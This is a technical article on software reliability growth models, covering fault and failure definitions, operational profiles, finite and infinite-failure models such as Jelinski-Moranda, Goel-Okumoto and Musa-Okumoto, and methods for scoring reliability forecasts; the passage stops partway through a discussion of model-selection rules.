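# Software reliability growth models and diminishing returns from fault removal

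## Faults, failures and reliability growth

Software reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a given amount of use in a given environment. A reliability growth model describes statistically how failures become rarer as people test a program and find and fix the causes of its failures. Engineers began building such models in the early 1970s, mainly because managers wanted to know when a program would be good enough to release. In most of these models, the failure rate falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The degree of slowing affects how much testing and repair a program needs to reach a very low failure rate.

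A failure is an event in which the running system does not do what it should. A fault is a defect that makes the program fail on some inputs. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, calls the inputs on which a given fault produces a failure its "fail set". A fail set can be very small.

### A program that is wrong twice in a million

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and in 1984 the experimenters ran every accepted version on a million more. Version 1 failed two of them. The experimenters found one fault in it, which was present throughout the million tests but caused only those two failures.

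Its fault rate, or how often this one fault causes failures per unit of use, was therefore about two per million tests, a rough estimate because it is based on only two failures. Because version 1 had no other known fault, this was also the failure rate of the whole program. When a program has several faults, its failure rate differs from the rate of any single fault, and the number of faults is a poor guide to the number of failures. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times.

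Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Of these, 27 never failed in a million tests, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Only six of the 27 programs written by students never failed. The agents' most common mistake illustrates a fault with a limited fail set. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program should find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For some triples the two circles are the same, so the faulty code still gives the correct answer.

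Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that software failures are described with probability because nobody knows exactly which inputs will come next or which of the untried ones would cause a failure. Anyone who knew which inputs would cause a failure could fix the fault. The program itself is deterministic, so if it fails on an input once, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault.

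### One fault, two users

How often a fault causes failures depends on how often users' inputs fall in its fail set. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Two users with different profiles can experience very different reliability from identical copies of a program.

The best-documented case is a hardware fault, but it is a design fault, as software faults are. Intel's 1994 Pentium chip used a lookup table for division. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a mathematical mistake left 16 entries out of the table. Five of the missing entries produce wrong quotients. The other 11 don't affect any division, so they are not faults by the definition above.

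Intel assumed that every bit pattern was equally likely in both the dividend and the divisor. On that assumption, one division in 9 billion goes wrong, so a spreadsheet user who does 1,000 divisions a day would meet an error once in 9 million days. Intel gave this as 27,000 years, although 9 million days is closer to 25,000.

IBM Research (1994) looked instead at the numbers that spreadsheets divide by. A computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 gets a number very close to 3 whose binary form contains a long run of ones, the pattern that puts a divisor at risk. When IBM added and subtracted random amounts in dollars and cents, between one result in 300 and one in 2,000 had this pattern. IBM took one in 1,000 as typical and guessed roughly that one numerator in 100,000 would then trigger the error, which gives one wrong division in 100 million. It also estimated that a user who recalculates for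 15 minutes a day does 4.2 million divisions in that time, and so would get one error every 24 days.

The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. The operational profile accounts for a factor of only about 90, and the remaining factor of 4,200 comes from how many divisions each company thought a person does in a day. The chip's failure rate depended on how it was used, and Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, found an even wider spread across profiles. Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* gives his error rates, which range from one in 40 billion operations on perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most exposed applications.

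Operational profiles also change over time. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a fault in the binary search routine he wrote for Java's standard library. The routine finds the middle of a sorted list by adding two positions and halving the sum, but in a list of about a billion elements or more, the sum can exceed the largest integer the variable can hold. The code stayed the same for about nine years before lists grew long enough for the fault to break someone's program.

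Engineers who want to test for reliability therefore write the profile down. John Musa, a Bell Labs manager who became one of the founders of the field, gives an example adapted from an AT&T call-forwarding service in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999). Forwarding a fax has probability 0.15, adding a subscriber 0.0005 and recovering from a hardware failure 0.000001. Fax forwarding then gets 15% of the test cases. Musa makes an exception for critical operations, such as recovery from a hardware failure, which tests in proportion to use would almost never exercise.

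### Units of use

The figure of 4,200 in the Pentium dispute shows the problem with stating reliability in days. A program cannot fail when nobody runs it, so two weeks without a failure may mean that the software is good or that its users were on holiday. Until 1975, modelers worked in calendar time. Musa then proposed execution time, the time the processor spends running the program, and Lyu reports substantial evidence that growth models work better with it.

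Calendar time and execution time can differ greatly. A sample printout in Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling*, from a project in 1973, records 136 failures over 96 days of testing, during which the program ran for about 25 hours.

Where processor time means little to users, engineers measure use in telephone calls, transactions, pages printed or vehicle miles. The unit should track how much opportunity the system has had to fail. Even then, an hour of testing need not equal an hour of service, because testers leave out routine operation. Knight and Leveson's test cases each represented an unusual radar event. If such events occur every ten minutes, they calculated, a million tests correspond to about twenty years of operation. At that rate, version 1 would fail about once in ten years.

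### Random failures in time

Suppose that each input has the same small chance *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* inputs all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) for small *p*. Version 1, with *p* at two in a million, has about a 14% chance of passing a million new tests without a failure. Version 22, the worst of the student programs, had roughly one chance in seven of passing 200 such tests, and it did pass its acceptance test.

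In continuous use the same reasoning leads to the Poisson process. Failures arrive at random at an average rate λ, the failure rate, and past failures have no influence on when the next one comes. The probability of exactly *k* failures in an amount of use *t* is

P(*k*) = (λ*t*)ᵏ e^(−λ*t*) / *k*!

With *k* = 0 this becomes e^(−λ*t*), the probability of no failure. The time until the next failure then follows an exponential distribution, and its average, 1/λ, is the mean time to failure (MTTF). A system with an MTTF of 1,000 hours has only a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing.

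If a program has several faults that cause failures independently, its failure rate λ is the sum of the faults' individual rates, and removing a fault subtracts its rate from the total. Once people start fixing faults, λ changes over time and the failure process becomes a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. The expected number of failures up to time *t*, usually written μ(*t*), is the area under the curve of λ from 0 to *t*.

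The assumption that failures are independent is reasonable for many programs. Lyu cites Musa's study of failure data from 15 projects, which found no significant correlation between failures, but also mentions systems whose failures come in clusters.

### Test, fail, fix, continue

Reliability growth comes from a simple cycle. Testers draw inputs from the operational profile and run the program until it fails. They record how much use it took, programmers find the fault and remove it, and testing resumes. Lyu gives a typical record of 24 failures in 72 hours. Grouped in fours, the failures took longer and longer to arrive, with one exception:

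| Failures | Hours of testing for these four | Hours of testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 4th | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 5th to 8th | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| 9th to 12th | 9.5 | 25.2 |
| 13th to 16th | 6.7 | 31.9 |
| 17th to 20th | 12.2 | 44.1 |
| 21st to 24th | 26.6 | 70.7 |

The total number of failures, plotted against time, rises steeply and then flattens. Growth models try to describe and extend this concave curve. The first failure came after half an hour of testing, while the last came 10.7 hours after the one before it. The pattern is much easier to see at the end than along the way. After 32 hours, the latest four failures had arrived faster than the first four, and a manager looking at the record would have seen no sign of improvement.

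Reliability growth models depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the tests follow the operational profile. If they don't, the curve describes the reliability that testers experience, which may differ from what users get. The second is perfect repair, meaning that each fix removes its fault and adds no new one. Regulators in the UK nuclear industry reject the second assumption. Littlewood and Strigini report that these regulators treat any changed program as a new one, whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch.

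Real curves are less smooth than either assumption suggests. In Musa's call-forwarding example, the failure rate starts at almost 16 times the target and falls during testing, with two substantial swings back up. He writes that such swings usually come from changes to the program during testing and changes in the mix of tests. He advises waiting until the estimated rate is half the target before considering release, to allow for statistical error.

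### Where the models came from

Hardware engineers modeled reliability growth before software engineers did. In 1956, Northrop Aircraft developed a model of how design changes improve reliability. Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models for software in 1972, and Littlewood and Verrall, Musa, and Goel and Okumoto published theirs later that decade. According to Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, the models differ mainly in what they treat as uncertain. Jelinski and Moranda assume a fixed number of faults that contribute equally to the failure rate, Goel and Okumoto treat the number of failures as random, and Littlewood and Verrall include prior judgment about the programmers and the task. Musa recalls in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that he took up the subject in 1973 under pressure to deliver better software sooner and for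 less money. To relieve that pressure, Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, proposed a way to estimate how much testing a project needs to reach a chosen mean time to failure (MTTF), convert that estimate into calendar dates, and revise both as failures occur.

### From one failure a day to one in a billion hours

The reliability required of a system varies enormously. The target in Musa's 1973 printout was an MTTF of 27.8 hours, or roughly one failure per day of running. The rule for flight control software in airliners is usually read as one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Chip makers also count failures per billion hours. A worked example in Intel's *Failure Rates* has a programmable chip with 5,000 failures per billion hours, or one in about 23 years.

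| Failures per hour | Mean time to failure | System | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻² | 28 hours | Program in system test, 1973 | Target (Musa) |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 24 days (calendar time) | Flawed Pentium, spreadsheet user | Estimate (IBM Research) |
| 10⁻⁵ | About 10 years | Version 1 of the interceptor program | Calculated from test results (Knight and Leveson) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 years | Programmable chip | Worked example (Intel) |
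| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | Aircraft electronics software | Tentative estimate from official records (Littlewood and Strigini) |
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,900 years | Safety-related functions of control and monitoring systems | Estimate from operation (Littlewood and Strigini) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years | Airliner flight control | Requirement (Littlewood and Strigini) |

Measuring reliability in hours does not suit every system. A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers state its reliability per demand. For some of these systems, the requirement is a fairly modest one failure in 10,000 demands. Telephone companies care about downtime, and AT&T's 4ESS switches were out of service for less than two hours in 40 years.

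The estimates for aircraft electronics and control systems became available only after the systems had been in service for a very long time, but an airliner's flight control software has to meet its requirement before the airliner carries passengers.

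## Models with a finite and an infinite number of failures

Engineers predict failure rates they have not yet observed by extending a curve beyond their data, so the prediction depends on the formula they choose. If testing and repair went on forever, μ(*t*), the expected number of failures by time *t*, would level off at some total in a finite-failure model and keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly, in an infinite-failure model. The choice of model also matters over finite periods, because two curves that roughly agree for the first 200 hours can give failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand at hour 1,000.

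### Counting down from N

Jelinski and Moranda's model starts with a program that contains *N* faults, all with the same fault rate φ. Failures arrive independently and at random, and the operational profile stays the same. Repair is immediate and perfect. The program's failure rate is therefore *N*φ before the first failure and (*N* − 1)φ before the second. Before the *i*-th failure it is

λᵢ = φ(*N* − *i* + 1)

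Every fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount, and the rate reaches zero at the *N*-th fix. With *N* = 100 and φ = 0.01 per hour, the program starts at one failure per hour. The rate falls to one failure every two hours after 50 fixes and to zero after 100.

Plotted against time, the failure rate follows a curve. A fault with rate φ escapes detection for *t* hours with probability e^(−φ*t*), so the expected number of faults found by then is

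μ(*t*) = *N*(1 − e^(−φ*t*))

Progress slows only because fewer faults are left to find. The last fix lowers the failure rate as much as the first, but the fault it removes takes much longer to find.

Goel and Okumoto reach the same curve from a different starting point. They treat failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process and assume that the failure rate is proportional to the expected number of faults still undetected, with perfect and immediate repair:

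dμ/d*t* = *b*(*a* − μ)

With no failures at time zero, the solution is μ(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)), and the failure rate is λ(*t*) = *ab*e^(−*bt*). The parameter *b* corresponds to φ and *a* to *N*, but *a* is the expected total number of failures, and the actual total varies around it.

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, explains why a single debugging record cannot show which of the two models is right. Once the number of failures is known, both models give the same probabilities for when those failures happened, so the failure times cannot distinguish them. Only the number itself is left, and a single number is not enough to tell whether it was fixed in advance or came up by chance. Writing and debugging the program many times would in theory settle the matter, but projects normally have one program and one record.

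Musa's basic model has this form too, with execution time τ in place of *t*:

λ(τ) = λ₀e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀)

The initial failure rate is λ₀ and the expected total number of failures is ν₀. Musa connected these parameters to things an engineer might know before testing starts. In Pai's account, φ is the number of times the processor could run straight through the whole program per unit of time, multiplied by the fault exposure ratio, which is the average number of failures each remaining fault causes in one such pass. Another constant, the fault reduction factor, allows for differences between the number of failures and the number of faults removed.

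Many later models change one assumption and keep the finite total. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, lists several S-shaped curves that allow for a slow start, such as μ(*t*) = *N*(1 − (1 + *bt*)e^(−*bt*)). Its failure rate begins at zero, peaks at *t* = 1/*b* and then declines, as it might if testers needed time to learn the system. Goel and Okumoto also proposed a version with imperfect debugging, in which the failure rate before the *i*-th failure is φ(*N* − *p*(*i* − 1)). Setting *p* = 1 gives Jelinski and Moranda's model, while *p* = 0.9 means that ten attempted fixes remove nine faults on average. The formula accounts for fixes that fail but not for fixes that add new faults.

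### Littlewood's objection to equal faults

Bev Littlewood, a mathematician at City University in London, objected to the idea that every fix improves reliability by the same amount. If faults cause failures at different rates, random testing tends to find the ones with high rates first. *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, by Littlewood and Sofer, gives the full argument.

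If a program has two faults, with rates of 0.1 and 0.001 per hour, the chance that the first failure comes from the larger fault is 0.1/0.101, or 99%. Removing that fault cuts the failure rate from 0.101 to 0.001 per hour. The other fault then takes 1,000 hours to appear, on average, and removing it eliminates only the last 1% of the original failure rate. With many unequal faults, the failure rate plotted against the number of fixes drops steeply and then flattens out. Littlewood and Sofer call this a "law of diminishing returns". A straight line fitted to such a curve runs below it at the right-hand end, where the latest data are, so anyone who uses the line will overestimate the program's reliability and expect the last fault too soon.

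Anyone with failure data can test this argument. If the true relation flattens, a straight line refitted as failures accumulate should start lower and have a shallower slope each time. Littlewood and Sofer found this pattern in every set of Musa's failure data they analyzed, and knew of no other explanation for it.

Littlewood and Sofer also examined whether the estimation method was causing the errors. Users of the Jelinski-Moranda model usually use maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Littlewood and Sofer kept the assumption that all faults have equal rates but replaced maximum likelihood with a Bayesian calculation, which averages over all possible parameter values and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. The predictions improved on every data set, but most were still too optimistic. So poor estimation explained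 part of the error, and they attributed the rest to the assumption of equal rates.

The exponential curve does have a defense. For any finite set of faults whose rates have mean φ̄ and variance *s*², a Taylor expansion gives

μ(*t*) ≈ *N*(1 − e^(−φ̄*t*)) − ½*Ns*²*t*²e^(−φ̄*t*)

The leading term is the exponential curve, which Lyu concludes is a first-order approximation to every model with a finite number of faults. In his view, this partly explains the curve's practical success. He adds that equal fault rates don't require users to exercise all parts of a program equally. A fault with a large fail set in rarely used code can have the same rate as a fault with a small fail set in frequently used code.

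The approximation omits a correction term that is always negative and grows with the variance of the fault rates. Testers therefore find faults with unequal rates more slowly, in expectation, than they would find the same number of faults that all had the average rate. The approximation is safe only if fault rates are similar, and measurements of real programs suggest that they can differ enormously.

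### Letting the effect of a fix vary

In 1981, Littlewood published a model that gives each fault its own rate, drawn at random from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. With shape α and scale parameter β, the expected number of failures is

μ(*t*) = *N*(1 − (β/(β + *t*))^α)

The total is still finite, but the share of undetected faults now shrinks as a power of time instead of exponentially. For 100 faults whose rates average 0.01 per hour, the failure rate at hour 1,000 is about 0.00005 per hour if the rates are all equal. If they follow a gamma distribution with α = 1 and β = 100, it is about 0.008 per hour, or about 180 times as high.

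An earlier model does without counting faults at all. Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, base their analysis entirely on how long the program runs between failures. The time to the *i*-th failure follows an exponential distribution with rate λᵢ, as in Jelinski and Moranda's model, but λᵢ is itself random. It has a gamma distribution with shape α and mean α/ψ(*i*), where ψ(*i*) increases with each repair, usually as β₀ + β₁*i* or β₀ + β₁*i*². Averaging over the possible values of λᵢ gives a Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail than the exponential:

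P(*Tᵢ* > *t*) = (ψ(*i*)/(ψ(*i*) + *t*))^α

After *t* hours without a failure, the failure rate is α/(ψ(*i*) + *t*), so it falls even while nobody changes the program. If α = 2 and ψ(*i*) = 100 hours, the rate is 0.02 per hour just after the repair and 0.01 after 100 hours without a failure. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, it would stay the same until the next failure. Littlewood and Verrall's rate falls because it expresses what an observer should believe, and a long period without failures is evidence that the last repair went well.

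The model also drops the assumption of perfect repair. Because λᵢ is random, a repair can make the program worse, although the failure rate tends to fall over successive repairs. If ψ(*i*) is linear, the average failure rate α/(β₀ + β₁*i*) drops less with each repair than with the one before. This meets Littlewood's objection without assuming anything about the number of faults. If α is also greater than 1, the number of failures eventually grows in proportion to the square root of time, so it has no upper limit.

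### Curves that never level off

Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 builds diminishing returns directly into the curve. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, present it as the result of reversing the basic model's assumption about faults. Some faults are more likely than others to cause failures, and the improvement from each fix declines exponentially as fixes accumulate. They recommend it especially for programs whose users exercise some functions far more than others. In symbols, the failure rate depends on the expected number of failures so far:

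λ = λ₀e^(−θμ)

With θ = 0.02, each fix removes about 2% of whatever failure rate is left. Moranda had already proposed a step-by-step version, in which each fix multiplies the failure rate by a constant below one. To get a curve in time, write λ as dμ/d*t*, so that e^(θμ)dμ = λ₀d*t*, and integrate from zero:

μ(*t*) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θ*t*)

λ(*t*) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θ*t*)

The logarithm grows without limit. Once *t* is large, halving the failure rate requires doubling the total testing time, but in Goel and Okumoto's model the failure rate halves at regular intervals.

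Duane's power law began as a regularity observed in hardware, not as a theory of faults. The expected number of failures is μ(*t*) = *kt*^β, with β between 0 and 1, and the failure rate is *k*β*t*^(β−1). Cumulative failures plotted against time form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If β = 0.5, testing must run four times as long to produce twice as many failures, and the failure rate halves over that period. If β = 1, reliability does not grow.

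Crow later turned Duane's rule into a Poisson process. Bar-Lev, Lavi and Reiser (1992) point out in *Bayesian Inference for the Power Law Process* that engineers also apply this process to machines they repair repeatedly. The formula awkwardly gives an infinite failure rate at time zero. Miller's generalized version avoids this by starting the clock later, as if the program had already been through some debugging.

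### A pair of curves that part company

Goel and Okumoto's model with *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.01 per hour starts at one failure per hour, as does Musa and Okumoto's with λ₀ = 1 per hour and θ = 0.02.

| Hours | Failures so far, Goel-Okumoto | Failures so far, Musa-Okumoto | Failures per hour, Goel-Okumoto | Failures per hour, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
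| 100 | 63.2 | 54.9 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 119.9 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 99.995 | 152.2 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

At hour 200 the curves are six failures apart. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its mean. Here it is about nine failures, so a recorded total of 83 would give no reason to prefer either curve. At hour 100 the gap is about one standard deviation. These parameters were not chosen to make the curves agree, and fitting both models to the same 200 hours of data could bring the curves closer still.

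By hour 1,000, the two predicted failure rates differ by a factor of about 1,000. The predicted rate falls to one failure per 1,000 hours after 691 hours on Goel and Okumoto's curve and after 49,950 hours on Musa and Okumoto's.

### Miller's family of models

Miller showed that most of these models are versions of a single one. He assumes that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, independently of the others, and that programmers remove it the first time it does. The time until each fault appears then has an exponential distribution, and the failure record is simply those times in order. Hence the name, exponential order statistics. If the faults have rates λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, then

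μ(*t*) = Σ(1 − e^(−λᵢ*t*))

λ(*t*) = Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ*t*)

Nothing else enters the formulas, so choosing a growth model of this kind amounts to guessing how the fault rates are distributed.

| Fault rates | Growth model | Expected failures in unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | Jelinski-Moranda, Goel-Okumoto, Musa's basic model | Finite |
| Drawn from a gamma distribution | Littlewood (1981) | Finite |
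| Each roughly a fixed fraction of the next larger one | Musa-Okumoto | Infinite |
| Falling as a power of the fault's rank | Duane's power law | Infinite |

One formula covers all the models in the table, a family Miller suggests calling the J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C model. The expected number of faults with rates near λ is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ), and the choice of α and β determines the model. As α and β grow together toward infinity, the faults' rates become equal and the result is Goel and Okumoto's curve. Smaller positive values of α give the curve of Littlewood's 1981 model, and α = 0 gives Musa and Okumoto's. When α is between 0 and −1, the model becomes Duane's as β shrinks to zero. The expected number of faults becomes infinite when α reaches zero, but the curve does not change abruptly there. Miller writes that there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models when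 the data cover a limited period. If the true model were Littlewood's with α close to zero, Musa and Okumoto's might well fit the data better.

Littlewood and Verrall's model falls outside Miller's family because it assumes that the times between failures are independent. Miller notes that a model in the family with three or more faults can have independent times only if all the fault rates are equal. But a Poisson process can have the same expected number of failures over time as Littlewood and Verrall's model, and Musa and Okumoto used such a process to include the model in their comparisons.

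Miller's assumptions are approximations too. In experiments at a NASA laboratory, G. E. Migneault saw faults interact. A program with two faults could have a higher failure rate than the sum of the rates each fault produced alone. The exponential distribution can also be a poor fit if the inputs change systematically over time.

### Why early data cannot decide

Early failure data contain a good deal of information about faults with high rates but almost none about faults with low rates. Suppose the earlier Goel-Okumoto program, with its 100 expected faults that each appear about once in 100 hours, had another 100 that each appear about once in 100,000 hours. Together, the extra faults would cause an average of 0.2 failures in the first 200 hours, and most projects would see no sign of them. At hour 1,000 they would add 0.001 failures per hour, raising the program's failure rate to about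 23 times what the original curve gives.

In *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, Sofer and Miller worked out what range of future failure rates is consistent with the data when no particular formula is assumed. Under random use and perfect repair, the failure rate must be completely monotone, which means that it falls ever more slowly and its higher derivatives keep alternating in sign. They fitted the past data with a sequence of failure rates that obeys this rule up to a chosen order, then looked for the highest and lowest ways to continue the sequence. S-shaped curves break the rule because their failure rate rises at first, so they need some other explanation, such as a change in how people test.

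If the only requirements are that the failure rate never rises and that its fall never speeds up, the highest possible continuation is a flat line, meaning no further improvement, and the lowest falls in a straight line to zero. Both fit the past data equally well. Conditions on the higher derivatives narrow the gap between them without closing it, and a parametric model such as Goel and Okumoto's selects one path within that gap by assumption.

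In practice, the choice between the two kinds of model often depends on which has forecast better, and infinite-failure models do well by that measure. *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* (2022) compares 11 models of each kind on data from 16 projects and finds that the infinite-failure models could predict better, especially early in testing.

### Estimates of N

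Finite-failure models appeal to managers because they estimate how many faults are left. In Musa and Ackerman's example, a project has had 98 failures so far, and the basic model estimates an expected total of 105, with 95% confidence limits of 101 and 115. Those limits allow for chance in the data but depend on the assumption that fault rates are equal. Musa and Okumoto's model, fitted to the same failures, would not give a total.

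Even if the faults were equal, *N* would be hard to estimate. Littlewood and Sofer explain that, on the straight line of failure rate against number of fixes, the data lie at the left end, so they determine the initial failure rate fairly well. But *N* is where the line meets the horizontal axis, far to the right, and a small error in the slope moves that point a long way. Suppose the initial failure rate is one per hour. Then *N* is 100 if each fix lowers the rate by 0.01, and 200 if each fix lowers it by 0.005. After 30 fixes, the failure rate would be 0.7 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. An estimate of the current rate from ten further failures would be accurate only to within about 30%, which is too imprecise to distinguish the two cases.

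Estimates of *N* from real data can be extreme. In System 3, one of Musa's data sets, the estimate after each failure from the 25th to the 38th was equal to the number of faults already fixed, which implied that none remained, yet the program kept failing. In System 5, the estimate was infinite throughout the first 150 failures. The estimate is infinite whenever the times between failures show no upward trend, which can occur by chance even in data simulated from the Jelinski-Moranda model itself. In System 40, the estimates were often infinite in the first half of the record, and from the 76th failure to the 99th they implied that no faults remained.

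Forman and Singpurwalla showed in 1977 that estimates of *N* can be trusted only when debugging is nearly finished. Littlewood and Sofer reply that nobody knows when debugging has reached that point. Lyu reports that Meinhold and Singpurwalla, writing about the infinite estimates, held that people should question the method of inference rather than the model. Littlewood and Sofer's Bayesian version partly supports this view, since for System 3 it replaced false certainty with a probability that the program was perfect. Littlewood himself thought that *N* hardly mattered, because users experience failures rather than faults.

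### What "infinite" means for a finite program

Taken literally, an infinite-failure model of a program is false. A program has a finite number of instructions and runs on a machine with finite memory, so it can receive only finitely many different inputs. Under perfect repair, it can therefore fail only finitely many times.

A model with an infinite number of failures can still be a good approximation. An infinite list of faults need not give an infinite failure rate. If the faults have rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on per hour, the total is one failure per hour. Most of the faults on the list are so rare that no one will ever meet them, so it makes no practical difference whether the list ends. Miller proves that as a finite list gets longer, its failure times behave more like those of the infinite list. The number of failures also grows slowly. In the worked example, Musa and Okumoto's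 curve reaches about 265 failures after 10,000 hours and about 840 after a billion hours, and a program would not have to be very large to contain that many faults.

Faulty repair can also explain an infinite number of failures. If fixes sometimes introduce new faults, the number of failures can grow without limit even though the program is finite at every moment. For some time people associated infinite-failure models with poor repair or very uneven use. Jones and Gregory (1994), in *Infinite-failure models for a finite world*, used simulations to show that the models were also appropriate with perfect repair and uniform use.

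In Goel and Okumoto's finite-failure model, *a* is the average total number of failures, so the true total may be higher than *a* or as low as the number already seen. The chance that the program will never fail again is therefore always above zero, and equals e^(−(*a* − μ(*t*))). In the worked example, it is about one in 700,000 at hour 200, 51% at hour 500 and 99.5% at hour 1,000. *On a Method for Mending Time to Failure Distributions* points out that an MTTF does not exist if the next failure may never come, and that for most software this possibility is "too good to be true". Musa and Okumoto's curve, which differed from Goel and Okumoto's by only six failures at hour 200, gives an MTTF of about 21 hours at hour 1,000.

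## How well fitted growth curves predict

A growth curve can match every failure recorded so far and still give a poor forecast. Fitting means choosing parameters that bring the curve close to existing data, which is usually possible with a flexible formula. Forecasting is harder because the curve has to match failures that happen after the analyst has chosen the parameters.

In a simulation by Sofer and Miller, forecasts could be far off when the fitted formula differed from the curve that generated the failures. They generated failure records from known curves, with an average of 40 failures in the first 100 units of time, then fitted several formulas to each record and forecast only the next 25 units. When the failures followed a logarithmic curve like Musa and Okumoto's, the true expected number of further failures was 3.2. The average forecast was 3.3 from the logarithmic formula, 1.6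 from the exponential formula and 5.3 from the power law. When the failures followed a steep exponential curve, the true figure was 0.12, but the forecast from the logarithmic formula was 2.5, about twenty times too high.

The formula is also only one possible source of error. *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* (Abdel-Ghaly, 1986) describes a "prediction system" with three parts: a probability model, a method of estimating its parameters, and a procedure for turning the estimates into statements about future failures. An error in any part can ruin the forecast, and the parts are hard to check separately. For example, the usual theory of maximum likelihood assumes that the sample can keep growing, but in a finite-failure model the number of faults limits the sample size. Abdel-Ghaly therefore scored the forecasts themselves.

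### Scoring forecasts one failure at a time

Different models can give very different predictions for the same program. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) offered tools for judging which forecasts to trust on a particular project, rather than trying to find the best model in general.

The tools go through a failure record in order. After each failure, the analyst refits the model to the data so far and works out *Fᵢ*(*t*), the predicted probability that the next failure will arrive within *t* hours. When that failure arrives, after *tᵢ* hours, the analyst calculates

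*uᵢ* = *Fᵢ*(*tᵢ*)

If the model predicts an exponential distribution with an MTTF of 100 hours and the failure comes after 20 hours, *u* is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18.

When the forecasts are right, the values of *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them are below 0.1 and half are below 0.5. The u-plot shows the share of values that actually fall below each level. Good forecasts give a line close to the diagonal, and the largest vertical gap between the line and the diagonal measures the error. Suppose the model keeps predicting an MTTF of 100 hours when the true figure is 50. It gives the next failure a 50% chance of arriving within 69 hours, but 75% of failures arrive by then, so the u-plot is at 0.75 where it should be at 0.5. A line above the diagonal, as in this example, means that the forecasts are too optimistic.

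The u-plot ignores the order of the forecasts, so a model that is too optimistic early on and too pessimistic later can still score well. The y-plot can reveal such trends by plotting the running total of −ln(1 − *u*), which should rise steadily if the forecasts are right throughout.

To compare two models, the analyst uses the prequential likelihood, a sequential form of likelihood that comes from the statistician Philip Dawid. Each forecast assigns a probability density *fᵢ* to the time at which the failure actually came, and the model's score is the product of these densities:

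PL = *f*₁(*t*₁) × *f*₂(*t*₂) × … × *fₙ*(*tₙ*)

The ratio of two models' scores shows which has forecast better. A failure after 20 hours favors a model that predicted an MTTF of 50 hours over one that predicted 100 hours, by 1.6 to 1. A failure after 100 hours favors the 100-hour model by 1.4 to 1. If the true MTTF is 50 hours, the ratio after 20 failures is typically close to 50 to 1 in favor of the 50-hour model. The ratio only compares the two models, so the better one may still forecast badly.

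The u-plot can also improve forecasts. In 1990 Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell published a method called recalibration, in which the model learns from its past errors, as Littlewood (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, puts it. If *G* is the u-plot of the earlier forecasts, usually smoothed, the corrected forecast is

*F**(*t*) = *G*(*F*(*t*))

For the model that doubles the true MTTF, *G*(*u*) is 1 − (1 − *u*)². Substituting the model's forecast, 1 − e^(−*t*/100), for *u* gives 1 − e^(−*t*/50), which is the true distribution. Real u-plots are rougher because they are based on a few dozen failures. The correction helps only while the bias stays roughly the same.

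### Choosing a model by its record

By 1993, Littlewood thought these tools had largely solved the problem of choosing a model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that no model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can pick the most suitable one in advance. But an analyst can run many models on the same failures, track each one's accuracy, and gradually learn which to trust, if any. They add that nobody could yet convert a forecast for one environment into one for another.

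Peter Keiller of IBM and Miller had already tried something similar in 1991, with less encouraging results. They tested eight rules for choosing among six Poisson models on 20 data sets. Some rules picked the model with the best fit, while others picked the one with the best past forecasts, judged by u-plot, y-plot or prequential likelihood. After each tenth of a record, Keiller and Miller forecast how many failures the rest of it would contain.

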